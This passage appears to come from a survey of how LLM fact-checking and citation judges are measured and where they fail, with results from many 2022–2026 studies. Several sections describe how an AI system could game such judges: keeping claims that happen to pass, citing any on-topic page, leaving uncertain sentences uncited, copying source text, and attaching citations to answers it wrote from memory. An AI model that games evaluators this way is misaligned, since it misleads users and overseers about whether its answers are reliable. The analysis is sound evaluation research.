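Even if the search works perfectly and the judge reads every result carefully, the judge may find no evidence against a false claim, because nobody has written a page that refutes it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Before fact-checkers investigated, no source said that making the vaccines would not kill sharks, and nobody had a reason to say so. The fact-checkers traced the claim to an assumption that the vaccines contain squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and rebutted that assumption.

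Glockner and colleagues analysed 100 false or mostly false claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes, and set aside 25 that involved things like doctored images. The fact-checkers had found evidence that directly ruled out the claim in only 20 of the remaining 75 cases. In 35 they rebutted the source or reasoning behind the claim, and in 14 they traced it to a source that wasn't credible, such as a satirical article. In five they noted that no trusted evidence supported the claim, and in one they relied on experts. Most of these rebuttals require knowing where the claim came from, and a judge that sees only a sentence lacks that information.

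Glockner and colleagues then examined MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs real claims with Google results. For 69.7% of its 16,244 misinformation claims, the results included a fact-check of the claim or a page that discussed its truth, evidence that would not have existed when the claim was new. They inspected 100 of the other claims by hand. For 63, nothing in the results refuted the claim. For 40, something supported it, and in 35 of those cases the supporting page was itself misinformation. (The other five claims had come true later.)

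A judge that fails only contradicted claims would pass all 63. VeriScore fails any claim that no page supports, so the 35 are the ones it could wrongly pass. The claims in this study had all spread widely enough to attract fact-checkers, and widely shared falsehoods leave copies online. An error that a chatbot has just made up will usually have fewer copies.

*LLMpedia* (2026) prompts its judge to return "insufficient", and never to treat a claim as refuted, when the evidence does not mention it. This separates missing evidence from errors, but the scoring rule must still specify whether "insufficient" counts for or against an answer. Some tests now exclude pages newer than the claim. When Chen, He and Li did this on the open web, DEFAME running on GPT-4o labelled only 54.5% of claims correctly.

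*Attacks by Content* (2025) is more practical and suggests that AI agents consult databases of old fact-checks. Researchers regard using these as "cheating", but they are highly effective evidence because misleading claims tend to recur. This is sensible for a judge in everyday use, but it doesn't help with claims that nobody has checked.

Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much more accurate a fact-checker appears when it searches only evidence that human annotators had used. They tested the same 293 claims on small collections built from that evidence, then on about twenty million Wikipedia passages or large archives of web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points with the larger collections. Letting the system plan questions or search again did not restore the lost accuracy.

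### Why it matters that the writer can choose

A rare error does little harm if false claims reach the judge at random. It matters more if the writer can try many claims and keep the ones that pass. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a search wrongly confirms 5% of false claims and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n false claims passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

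which is 64% for n = 20.

Real errors are not independent. If the twenty claims are rewordings of one falsehood and the search treats all wordings alike, they pass or fail together, and the chance that any is confirmed stays at 5%. Suppose instead that the search wrongly confirms 20% of false claims on the quarter of topics with thin coverage and none on the rest, which still averages 5%. A writer who picks one topic at random and makes twenty independent attempts there succeeds about 25% of the time, because the search makes no such errors on three-quarters of topics. But a writer who knows which topics are thinly covered succeeds almost 99% of the time. Correlation makes blind guessing less likely to succeed, but it helps any person or training process that can find where the errors cluster.

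Most of the judges measured so far have false support rates above 5%. *FactReview* (2026), a system that checks the claims in scientific papers, comes close at 6.8%. Even the best methods in the tests by Zheng and colleagues had a rate of 36%, which would give three independent attempts a 74% chance of at least one success. The claims tested were ordinary model errors, however, and claims picked to fool a judge could succeed more or less often.

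Choosing does not require intent. A system that picks the best-supported of several drafts will sometimes select one because its errors happened to pass.

### Searching for the opposite

If searching for a claim brings up pages that agree with it, an obvious remedy is to search for its negation too. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) had a language model write a negated version of each claim, searched Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for both versions, and gave a judge the combined evidence. Accuracy typically rose by 2% to 10% in relative terms. With Google and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, it rose from 55.0% to 60.7% on scientific claims. Accuracy fell in some combinations. With Wikipedia and the 405-billion-parameter Llama, it dropped from 37.9% to 34.0% on real-world claims.

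Two details of the method may have limited the gains. First, some of the negated claims do not contradict the originals. One of the printed examples turns "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into the statement that 95% is not, which means the same thing. Another turns a claim that a vitamin B12 deficiency raises homocysteine into one that a surplus lowers it, and both could be true. Second, the system ranks the combined sentences by their similarity to the original claim and keeps only the top ones, so it can drop a refutation that is worded differently from the claim before the judge sees it. Higher accuracy also does not necessarily mean fewer false acceptances.

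### Reading the whole page

Opening a page restores the context that a snippet cuts off. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) compares answers based only on snippets with answers for which the model opened a page, using models that answer questions through search. Given identical results, some models almost always opened a page, while others answered from snippets alone in up to 76% of cases. Answers based only on snippets had unfaithful citations 6.4% of the time, against 2.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The rates of out-of-date answers were 6.4% and 1.3%. The models chose when to open a page, so easier questions may account for part of these differences. Judging a claim is also a somewhat different task from answering a question, so the rates may differ for judges.

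A judge given full pages may still not use what is on them. When Pavlíček and colleagues used small evidence stores, the fact-checker returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators' evidence either supported or refuted. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of these claims. It declined to decide on 15, and automatic rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

### Asking for a refutation

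A judge can also be told to look for what is wrong with a claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives the same passages to two copies of a model. The Advocate looks for the strongest case that the evidence allows, while the Challenger looks for counter-evidence, missing qualifiers and errors of context. Either may conclude that the claim is true or false. This is meant to catch misreadings like the blank notepad, but the passages are fixed, so the Challenger can't bring in a page that the search missed.

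Guidance during the search can help prevent this error. Chen, He and Li turned Agence France-Presse's published fact-checking guidelines into instructions that an AI agent consults as it works. They added these to DEFAME and called the result SkillCheck. With GPT-4o, accuracy on real-world claims rose from 70.8% to 74.8%, and guiding the search alone accounted for three of those four points. On the Barrett claim, SkillCheck accepted that she had used no notes, found no primary source for the quotation, and rejected it.

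The same strictness kept SkillCheck from confirming a true claim, that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. DEFAME accepted estimates of 53% to 54% as close enough. SkillCheck required a statistic for the exact year, 2020, and found only a presidential speech that gave the figure without a source, so it returned "not enough information".

This trade-off recurs wherever researchers make a judge more demanding. In *FactReview*, loosening the evidence threshold raised the share of claims the system could settle from 77.6% to 84.7%, but also raised its false support rate from 6.8% to 10.4%. Pavlíček and colleagues' automatic rules accept a "supported" verdict only if the judge has also marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. In one case, the judge reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day but entered "supported" as its verdict, and the rule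 blocked the false acceptance. On real-world claims, though, the rules together lowered accuracy by six points. That loss may be worth accepting when someone is trying to exploit the judge's score, though not for a benchmark.

### When the label is wrong

All these error rates depend on the human labels being right. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verifying the Verifiers*, using 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, each example a statement paired with a document. They ran four strong models and picked out the examples where a model disagreed with the human label. They then used three model-based checks to keep only the cases where that model's reasoning looked complete, coherent and sound, and examined the remaining 344 by hand. The model was wrong in only 68 of them, the label was wrong in 117, and 159 were ambiguous.

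In one ambiguous example, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as names for the same football club, Manchester United. This wasn't explicit in the document, so an annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have marked the statement as unsupported. Zhao and colleagues had the same difficulty when they reviewed 50 facts on which their annotators had disagreed. Plain mistakes caused 24% of the disagreements. Most of the others came from vague statements or different degrees of strictness, as with the claim that *City of Men* is a TV series, when a film has the same title.

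The 344 examples were the ones with the most convincing reasoning, so they don't show that four in five of all judge errors are mislabelled as errors. Across the whole collection, 6.7% of labels were wrong and 9.1% of examples were ambiguous. The clean-up reduced the number of examples labelled unsupported by about a fifth and slightly increased the number labelled supported. In some recorded false acceptances, therefore, the judge had correctly accepted a statement that annotators wrongly labelled unsupported, so published rates of false acceptance may be somewhat too high.

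Faulty labels also change how judges rank. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check statements against documents, fell from second of nine to fifth after the clean-up, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. On the ambiguous examples alone, MiniCheck matched the original labels far better than o1 did.

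## How is it measured whether a citation supports its sentence?

When an answer cites its sources, a judge can read the cited pages instead of running its own search. This removes the judge's search errors, because the writer has already chosen the evidence. The judge opens each cited page and decides whether it supports the sentence. Researchers disagree about which sentences to count, how to score a partly supported sentence, and what to do when a page will not open. These choices can change a score by tens of percentage points.

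### How a citation can fail

If the sentence "The Arden Bridge opened in 1931 and cost £2 million", about an invented bridge, has one citation, that citation can fail in several ways. At worst, the cited work does not exist. If it exists, the link may be dead or lead to a page about another bridge. The page may be about the right bridge but give neither the date nor the cost. If it gives only the date, it partially supports the sentence. It may also contradict the sentence by saying the bridge opened in 1934.

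A program can detect a dead link without reading any text, although it cannot always tell whether the page was removed or never existed. A rough comparison of topics catches a page on the wrong subject, such as the one about another bridge. To find missing facts, partial support or contradictions, a judge has to compare the sentence with the text of the page. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats existence and support as separate problems, since a reference can be real and correct in every detail and still not support the sentence. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to automate the comparison, divided failures of support into claims that the source contradicts and claims that go beyond it.

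### Citation precision and citation recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two scores that later studies have adapted. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. A citation that supports only part of its sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone.

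Here is a five-sentence answer about the same bridge, with letters for the cited pages:

| Sentence | Cites | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Arden Bridge opened in 1931. | A | A gives the date. |
| 2. It cost £2 million and took four years to build. | B, C | B gives only the cost, C only the building time. |
| 3. It is the longest bridge in the county. | none | |
| 4. About 40,000 vehicles cross it each day. | D | D calls it the county's longest bridge but has no traffic figure. |
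| 5. Engineers replaced its cables in 1998 and repainted it in 2005. | A, E | E mentions only the cables, A neither. |

Only sentences 1 and 2 of the five are fully supported, so citation recall is 40%. The citation of page A counts under sentence 1, and the citations of pages B and C count under sentence 2 because together the two pages support the whole sentence. The citation of page E doesn't count, because no page supports the claim about the repainting. Three of the six citations count, so citation precision is 50%.

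Neither score means much alone. An answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. If the bridge answer kept only its first citation, its precision would rise to 100%, but its recall would fall to 20%. Liu and colleagues combine the two scores in an F1 score, which is 0.44 for the original answer.

### From a human audit to automatic scores

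The test for support is older than these scores. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A sentence meets it if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence with "According to the source" added in front. For example, one sentence says that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source never states his age, but the sentence passes because a reader can work it out from his birth date, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The standard deliberately leaves out whether the source is right or reliable, which the paper suggested measuring separately.

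In early 2023, Liu and colleagues applied this standard to four chatbots that searched the web: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They asked each one 1,450 questions, and 34 trained annotators read the cited pages. On average, citation recall was 51.5% and citation precision was 74.5%. YouChat rarely cited anything, so its recall was 11.1%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%.

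A month after that audit, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a model trained to detect whether one text entails another. Its benchmark, ALCE, supplies questions and a fixed collection of 100-word passages, so other researchers can repeat the test without paying annotators. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, about half of what ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote lacked full support from the passages they cited.

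By then, several groups had built datasets for testing such judges, each with its own labels. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) merged seven of these datasets and reduced the labels to "attributable" and "not attributable". Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80%. In about 27% of the more than 300 errors examined, the human annotator had seen the whole web page but the model had seen only an excerpt, so these errors were due more to missing text than to poor judgment.

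### Citations in long research reports

The longest cited texts now come from deep research agents, systems that run many searches and write a report from what they find. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role in May 2026, using 130 questions. A program extracted each sentence and its links from the reports and then fetched the pages. The researchers scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the sentence's topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Language models judged topic and factual support. These are the results for five of the models:

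| Model | Link works | On topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks a few links and skims the pages would find little wrong with most of these reports, and so would a judge that checks only whether the links work and the pages are on topic. A model could satisfy such a judge by citing any page about the right subject.

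Onweller and colleagues then varied how much two of the models could search, from 2 tool calls to 150. As the number of calls rose, the share of citations that supported their sentence fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average drop of 42 percentage points. The shares with working links and on-topic pages never fell below 92%. At 150 calls, 99.2% of GPT-5.4's citations still led to a page on the right topic.

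Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload: a model that has read more pages mixes up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations. For example, an agent that has read more may also write more specific sentences, which are harder to support. The two models also declined very differently. More than half of GPT-5.4's loss came between 2 and 10 calls, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than six points over that range.

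*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) checks every source in an answer against every statement, including pairs that the answer does not link. It uses two grids, each with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix marks which sources each statement cites, and the support matrix marks which sources support it. Citation accuracy is the share of the answer's citations that are supported, so it resembles citation precision. Citation thoroughness is the share of marks in the support matrix that the answer cites. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, and the sources offer ten possible correct citations, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10.

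A sentence with one good citation satisfies recall, but it lowers thoroughness if three other listed pages also support it and the answer does not cite them. A system could raise its thoroughness by adding redundant citations. Redundant sources lower a separate measure, source necessity, which is the share of listed sources that an answer needs to cover all its supported statements. Three of the remaining five measures are the shares of relevant statements, unsupported statements and uncited sources. The other two, for debate questions, are whether the answer is one-sided and whether it is overconfident.

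Narayanan Venkit and colleagues ran 303 questions through public search chatbots and research agents in August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with 79.1% accuracy and 87.5% thoroughness. Perplexity's deep research mode had 58.0% accuracy and 9.1% thoroughness. The exact figures need some caution because Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. Also, for three of the research agents, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although they are defined as shares of different totals.

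### Where in the system the error starts

A research agent is often a team of models. Searchers summarise pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A score for the finished report does not show which of them lost a citation or invented a fact. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published in August, compare each model's output with the inputs that model received. They distinguish four errors:

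- a hallucination, which the inputs do not support;
- reliance on an input that had no citation;
- a sentence that drops its citations altogether;
- a sentence that keeps some of its citations but not enough to cover it.

They applied this to three leading open-source systems on 20 questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator, and most of those were lost or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and attached it to a source that did not contain it.

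The method probably overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors. It works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first model that made an error, so a sentence that went wrong twice counts only against the later model. When each model was scored separately, AI-Q's researchers made mistakes more often than its orchestrator, in 70.8% of their sampled sentences compared with 30.9%. Only 3.8% of the extracts that its searchers took from a single page had problems.

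Based on these figures, Hirsch and colleagues tested two repairs to AI-Q separately. In one test, they replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts. In the other, they told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to almost 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The gain in recall is less certain than its size suggests, because the standard errors on recall are three to four points. Ratings of the reports' overall quality hardly changed.

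### How counting rules change the score

The percentages in these studies are not comparable because each study counts differently. The table below shows how much the counting rules change the bridge answer's score. Each row after the first changes one of Liu and colleagues' rules and keeps the rest.

| Rule | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' rules | 40% | 50% |
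| Uncited sentences do not count | 50% | 50% |
| A citation also covers uncited sentences just before it | 60% | 57% |
| Partial support counts as support | 60% | 67% |
| Each page must support the sentence alone | 20% | 17% |
| Page D will not open, so its citation does not count | 40% | 60% |

Liu and colleagues held that every statement about the world needs a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) exempts sentences that repeat the question, reason from earlier sentences or draw only on the model's own knowledge. Its annotators put 13% of statements in these groups. The exemption for the model's own knowledge is the most doubtful, since a fact the model misremembers needs a source as much as any other.

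Xu and colleagues score answers in two modes. One penalises missing citations, and the other ignores uncited sentences, reasoning that users of commercial chatbots see only the cited pages. The second mode is easy to exploit because a writer who is unsure of a sentence can leave it uncited. Onweller and colleagues' program instead applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. This matches how many people cite, but the program can also judge that a page fails to support a sentence the writer never meant it to cover.

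Partial support is hard to judge automatically. ALCE fails a citation if the cited page does not support the whole sentence by itself and the other citations support it without that page. Suppose a sentence makes two points and cites three pages. The first page covers one point, the second covers the other, and the third also covers one of them. The third citation fails, even though the page is relevant. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, but at the time they had no model that could reliably recognise partial support.

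Xu and colleagues instead had annotators rate citations from 1 to 5 against everything the search had returned. A partly supporting page earns some credit if no better page was available, and a fully supporting page can lose points if the writer passed over a more credible one. Their automatic version of this rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings of whole answers. The correlation was 0.22 for the older recall score, which uses a small entailment model, and 0.53 for a similar recall score running on GPT-4o. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a stronger judge. The human ratings also followed Xu and colleagues' own guidelines, which favours their method.

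Whether a judge checks cited pages together or one by one matters most when a writer combines sources. Liu and colleagues judge the pages together, as does ALCE. Onweller and colleagues check each page separately and fail any citation the judge is unsure about. Under their method, both citations for sentence 2 in the bridge answer would fail, even though a reader could confirm the whole sentence by reading both pages. Their method should therefore give lower scores than Liu and colleagues' on the same reports.

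Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out about 15% of the pages because they would not open or could not be read. Leaving out page D raises precision in the table because it was a bad citation. If page C were missing instead, sentence 2 would lose half its support, and both recall and precision would fall to 20%. Leaving pages out also gives a model no reason to avoid citing dead or invented links. Hirsch and colleagues avoid the problem by judging the copies the system saved while searching, and they discard any address it never visited.

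A judge's access to a cited source can change from one day to the next. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) ran the same judging procedure twice on 500 citations, with identical prompts. About 17% of the verdicts changed, mostly because the judge could not verify some citations in one of the two runs.

### Good citations in a poor answer

The easiest way to make a citation support a sentence is to copy the sentence from the cited page. Gao and colleagues tested this on ALCE by submitting the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself. It scored 99.4% on both citation precision and recall, while ChatGPT's recall was 73.6%. Submitting only the first two sentences of the result scored 98.7%, and they read as fluently as ChatGPT's answers. But they contained only 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE reports fluency and correctness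 alongside the citation scores to expose this trick, but that works only if the benchmark's users look at all three.

Commercial systems may have been doing something similar. In the 2023 audit, chatbots with more precise citations tended to be rated less useful (a correlation of −0.96) and to copy more from their sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution. The cited pages supported these sentences, but the sentences didn't answer the question. The audit covered only four systems, so even a correlation this strong could be partly due to chance.

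A report can also get a high score by citing very little. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie et al., 2026) grades Chinese legal research reports. For each citation, it multiplies scores for whether the legal source exists, whether the report describes it correctly and whether it supports the point at hand, so a zero on any of these gives the citation a zero. The report's trust score is the average over its citations, and a report with no citations gets the maximum of 1.0. The legal product Farui had the highest trust score of seven systems (0.91), but it covered only 40% of the required issues and supplied almost no legal evidence. The final score multiplies trust by the sum of coverage and evidence, which put Farui last.

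### Two meanings of "faithful"

Many researchers call a citation faithful if the cited page supports the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls that correctness and reserves "faithful" for a citation whose page also helped to produce the sentence. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" based on its training and then search for a page that supports the answer. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the model would have written the same sentence without the page.

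Some systems are designed to write the answer first and add citations afterwards. Gao and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, which answered from memory before a program attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were nearly as correct as those written from the passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall was only 26.7%, against 73.6%. A support check easily caught this crude matching. A better search would find more pages that agree with the answer, but if a sentence is false, it could return a page that repeats the error, just as a judge's own search could. A judge that reads only the cited page would then see no evidence against the sentence.

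A citation can look the same whether or not the model used the source, so Wallat and colleagues tested for the difference by altering the sources. They had Command R+, a Cohere model built for answering from documents, answer questions using five passages. Then they copied a short phrase from the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that phrase and asked again. A model that cites what it has used should ignore the planted phrase. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

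Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 and added a control, checking how often the model would cite the passage with nothing planted in it. When they counted citations anywhere in the answer, the control rate was 100% for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, so a high raw rate for such passages may have nothing to do with the planted words. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was practically zero, and the planted words did have an effect. The small model Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation to the altered passage for about 14% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third and 3% on a set based on web pages. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot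 summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

The gap between 57% and 14% may be partly because Khan and Bhuyan used a different, much smaller model and counted all claims, including those where the phrase did not reappear. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. These agents moved their citations about as often as the original model did, so training them to answer correctly had not taught them to cite the page they used.

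In the Batman case, a support check would reject the new citation because the episode summary does not establish who played the part in the film. The check would accept the original citation whether the model had read Ledger's article or remembered the answer. To tell these two possibilities apart, someone has to change the sources and run the model again, which a judge that receives only the finished answer cannot do.

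## Do judges notice when a source says less than the claim?

A claim can cite a real page that the writer used and still overstate it, by being stronger, broader, more current or more exact than the page allows. For example, a writer might cite a study that found two things tend to occur together as evidence that one causes the other. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper on legal citations, gives the example of an answer that cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) for a 30-day deadline. The rule does set that deadline, but only for some appeals.

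Overstatement is useful for exploiting a judge. A claim that overstates its source still shares nearly all its words with the cited page, so a judge that mainly compares topics and names is likely to pass it.

### Five kinds of overstatement

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, built ForceBench to test this. They took passages cited by answers in existing datasets and paired each with two claims. The passage fully supports the first claim. The second is about the same people and events but in one respect goes beyond what the passage supports.

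| What is overstated | What the passage supports | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with up to a 40% risk of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child. | Taking it results in up to a 40% risk. |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–62. | Men were more susceptible. |
| Scope | In a trial, levetiracetam was not superior to phenytoin for children with a type of prolonged seizure. | It was not superior for patients with that type of seizure. |
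| Time | As of 2019, New Jersey had nine casinos, all in Atlantic City. | There are currently nine casinos in Atlantic City. |
| Number | Ebola's R0, the average number of people one patient infects, is typically around 1.5 to 2.0. | Ebola's R0 is 2.0. |

Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate pairs. They were told to ignore whether a claim was true and decide only what the passage allowed. They rejected pairs in which the stronger claim added an unrelated fact, because that would be an ordinary unsupported claim. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. After the researchers settled the disagreements and balanced the five kinds, 198 pairs remained, with 39 or 40 of each kind.

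### What the four judges did

The judge sees the passage with one claim at a time, never the two claims together. An ordinary prompt asks whether the passage supports the claim. "Fully supported" scores 1, "partially supported" scores 0.5, and any other answer scores 0. If s₁ is the score of the supported claim and s₂ the score of the overstated one, the violation rate is

V = (number of pairs with s₂ ≥ s₁) / (number of pairs).

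A tie counts as a violation because it gives no reason to prefer the accurate wording. A refusal or an unreadable reply for either claim also counts.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash on all 198 pairs, for a total of 792 comparisons. Under the ordinary prompt, the judges violated the expected order in 374 comparisons (47.2%). They did best on relation, where a word such as "causes" often reveals the overstatement, and worse on numbers, time and certainty.

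A crude program that counts the words a claim shares with the passage had a violation rate of only 32.8%. But this comparison favors the program, because its finely graded scores make it less likely to produce ties than a judge with three possible scores. The average gap between its scores for the two claims was 0.066, compared with 0.333 for the judges.

The researchers then changed the prompt to ask whether the claim was stronger than the passage warranted, and listed five ways it might be. The violation rate fell to 24.5%. ForceBench was built around the same five categories, so Wang and colleagues wrote two control prompts to test whether the list had simply told the judges what to look for. One asked whether the passage justified the claim at full strength but did not list the categories, and the rate was again 24.5%. The other listed irrelevant criteria, such as the source's authority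 and the clarity of the writing, and the rate rose to 50.9%. The improvement therefore seems to have come from asking about strength. The change of scale doesn't explain it, because all three prompts used a two-level score.

Almost all the remaining violations were ties. Because scores are either 0 or 1, the average gap of 0.754 implies that a judge preferred the overstated claim in only about one of the 792 comparisons. In the other failures, the judge accepted both claims, rejected both or gave no usable answer. A judge that rejects almost everything would also have a high violation rate, so the rate doesn't measure how often judges accept overstatements.

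### How often answers overstate

ForceBench cannot measure how common overstatement is, because Wang and colleagues chose passages with a clear limit that a claim could exceed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide an estimate for one field in *Verifiable by Construction*. They had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported the claims.

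Across the 14 models, 7,049 claims had a genuine quotation, and the judge found that 3,145 of them were not fully supported. In about 87% of these, the claim contained a detail missing from the quotation. For example, one answer advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the starting week was not in the quotation. Another 9% made a recommendation stronger than it was in the quotation, and 4% extended it to a wider group of patients. Only 12 claims presented an association as a cause.

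The judge found inflated strength, scope or causation in about 6% of the claims. The true share could be higher if the judge tends to miss overstatements. However, on a sample of 70 claims, its verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators, both authors of the paper (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81).

### A benchmark on which judges look too strict

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark to test whether cheap models can judge citations as well as expensive ones. The benchmark is one long synthetic report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to Antarctic penguins. The researchers altered about 60% of its cited claims, using 19 kinds of error. Some are plain mistakes, such as wrong dates and names or negations. Others resemble overstatement, such as exaggeration, overgeneralisation and old information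 presented as current. One altered claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one.

The report contains 624 claim-citation pairs. Six models labelled each pair, and a human reviewer checked their decisions and settled their disagreements. By these labels, the cited page supports the claim in only 18.4% of the pairs, or about 115.

Eight judges then decided whether each page supported its claim. Their F1 scores, which here combine the share of passed citations that are good with the share of good citations that pass, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. The confidence intervals all overlapped, so the results do not show that any judge was best. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, and price did not predict accuracy.

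The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors, such as half-truths and understatement, and nearly 100% of the negations. They also rejected 18% to 47% of the good citations. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is excessive strictness, not missed errors.

Their own figures support this for some judges but not for others. The F1 scores and false rejection rates together imply the following counts for the judges with the highest and lowest rates of false rejection:

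| Judge | Good citations rejected | Bad citations passed | Share of passed citations that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 of 115 (47%) | 12 of 509 (2%) | 16% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 of 115 (18%) | 71 of 509 (14%) | 43% |

GPT-5.4-mini passed more than three bad citations for every good one it rejected. It passed 26% of all citations, when only 18% should have passed. Two other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also passed too many.

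The high detection rates also call for caution, because a judge can reject an altered claim without noticing the alteration if the cited page never supported the original. The researchers left about 40% of the claims unaltered, but only 18.4% of the pairs have support, so many of the unaltered claims must also have had bad citations. All the results come from a single report, and two of the eight judges were among the six models that helped label its data.

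### Researchers who found a judge too lenient

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, March 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, offers contrary evidence. It examined ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Flash grades research reports on computer science questions, partly on citation precision and recall. Fifteen researchers in AI and language processing checked 80 claims from such reports against excerpts from the cited sources. They were to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every aspect of it.

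The researchers agreed with the judge on 69% of the 80 claims. In 85% of the disagreements, or roughly 21 claims, the judge had marked the claim as fully supported and the researcher had not. The judge was stricter than the researcher on about four claims. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an individual citation supported its claim.

Some of the disagreement came from unclear writing. The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Excluding its reports raised the two agreement rates to 75% and 81%.

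Human standards for what counts as support also vary. In another part of the study, experts rated the citations in several reports, and Hwang and colleagues checked how often the judge agreed with them on which of two reports had the higher citation recall. The judge agreed with the experts 63% of the time when the questions were close to the experts' own fields, but only 53% of the time when the experts had written the questions themselves, on topics they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations of what counts as support. Each comparison used 25 questions or fewer, so the difference may be due to chance.

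### Why the studies disagree

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good citations and 10% of bad ones, and only 20 of 100 citations are good. It passes 16 good citations and 8 bad ones, so a third of those that pass are bad. If 80 of the 100 were good, the same judge would pass 64 good citations and 2 bad ones, and only 3% of those that pass would be bad. In general, if g is the share of good citations, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate, the share of passed citations that are bad is

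(1 − g)a / [(1 − g)a + g(1 − r)].

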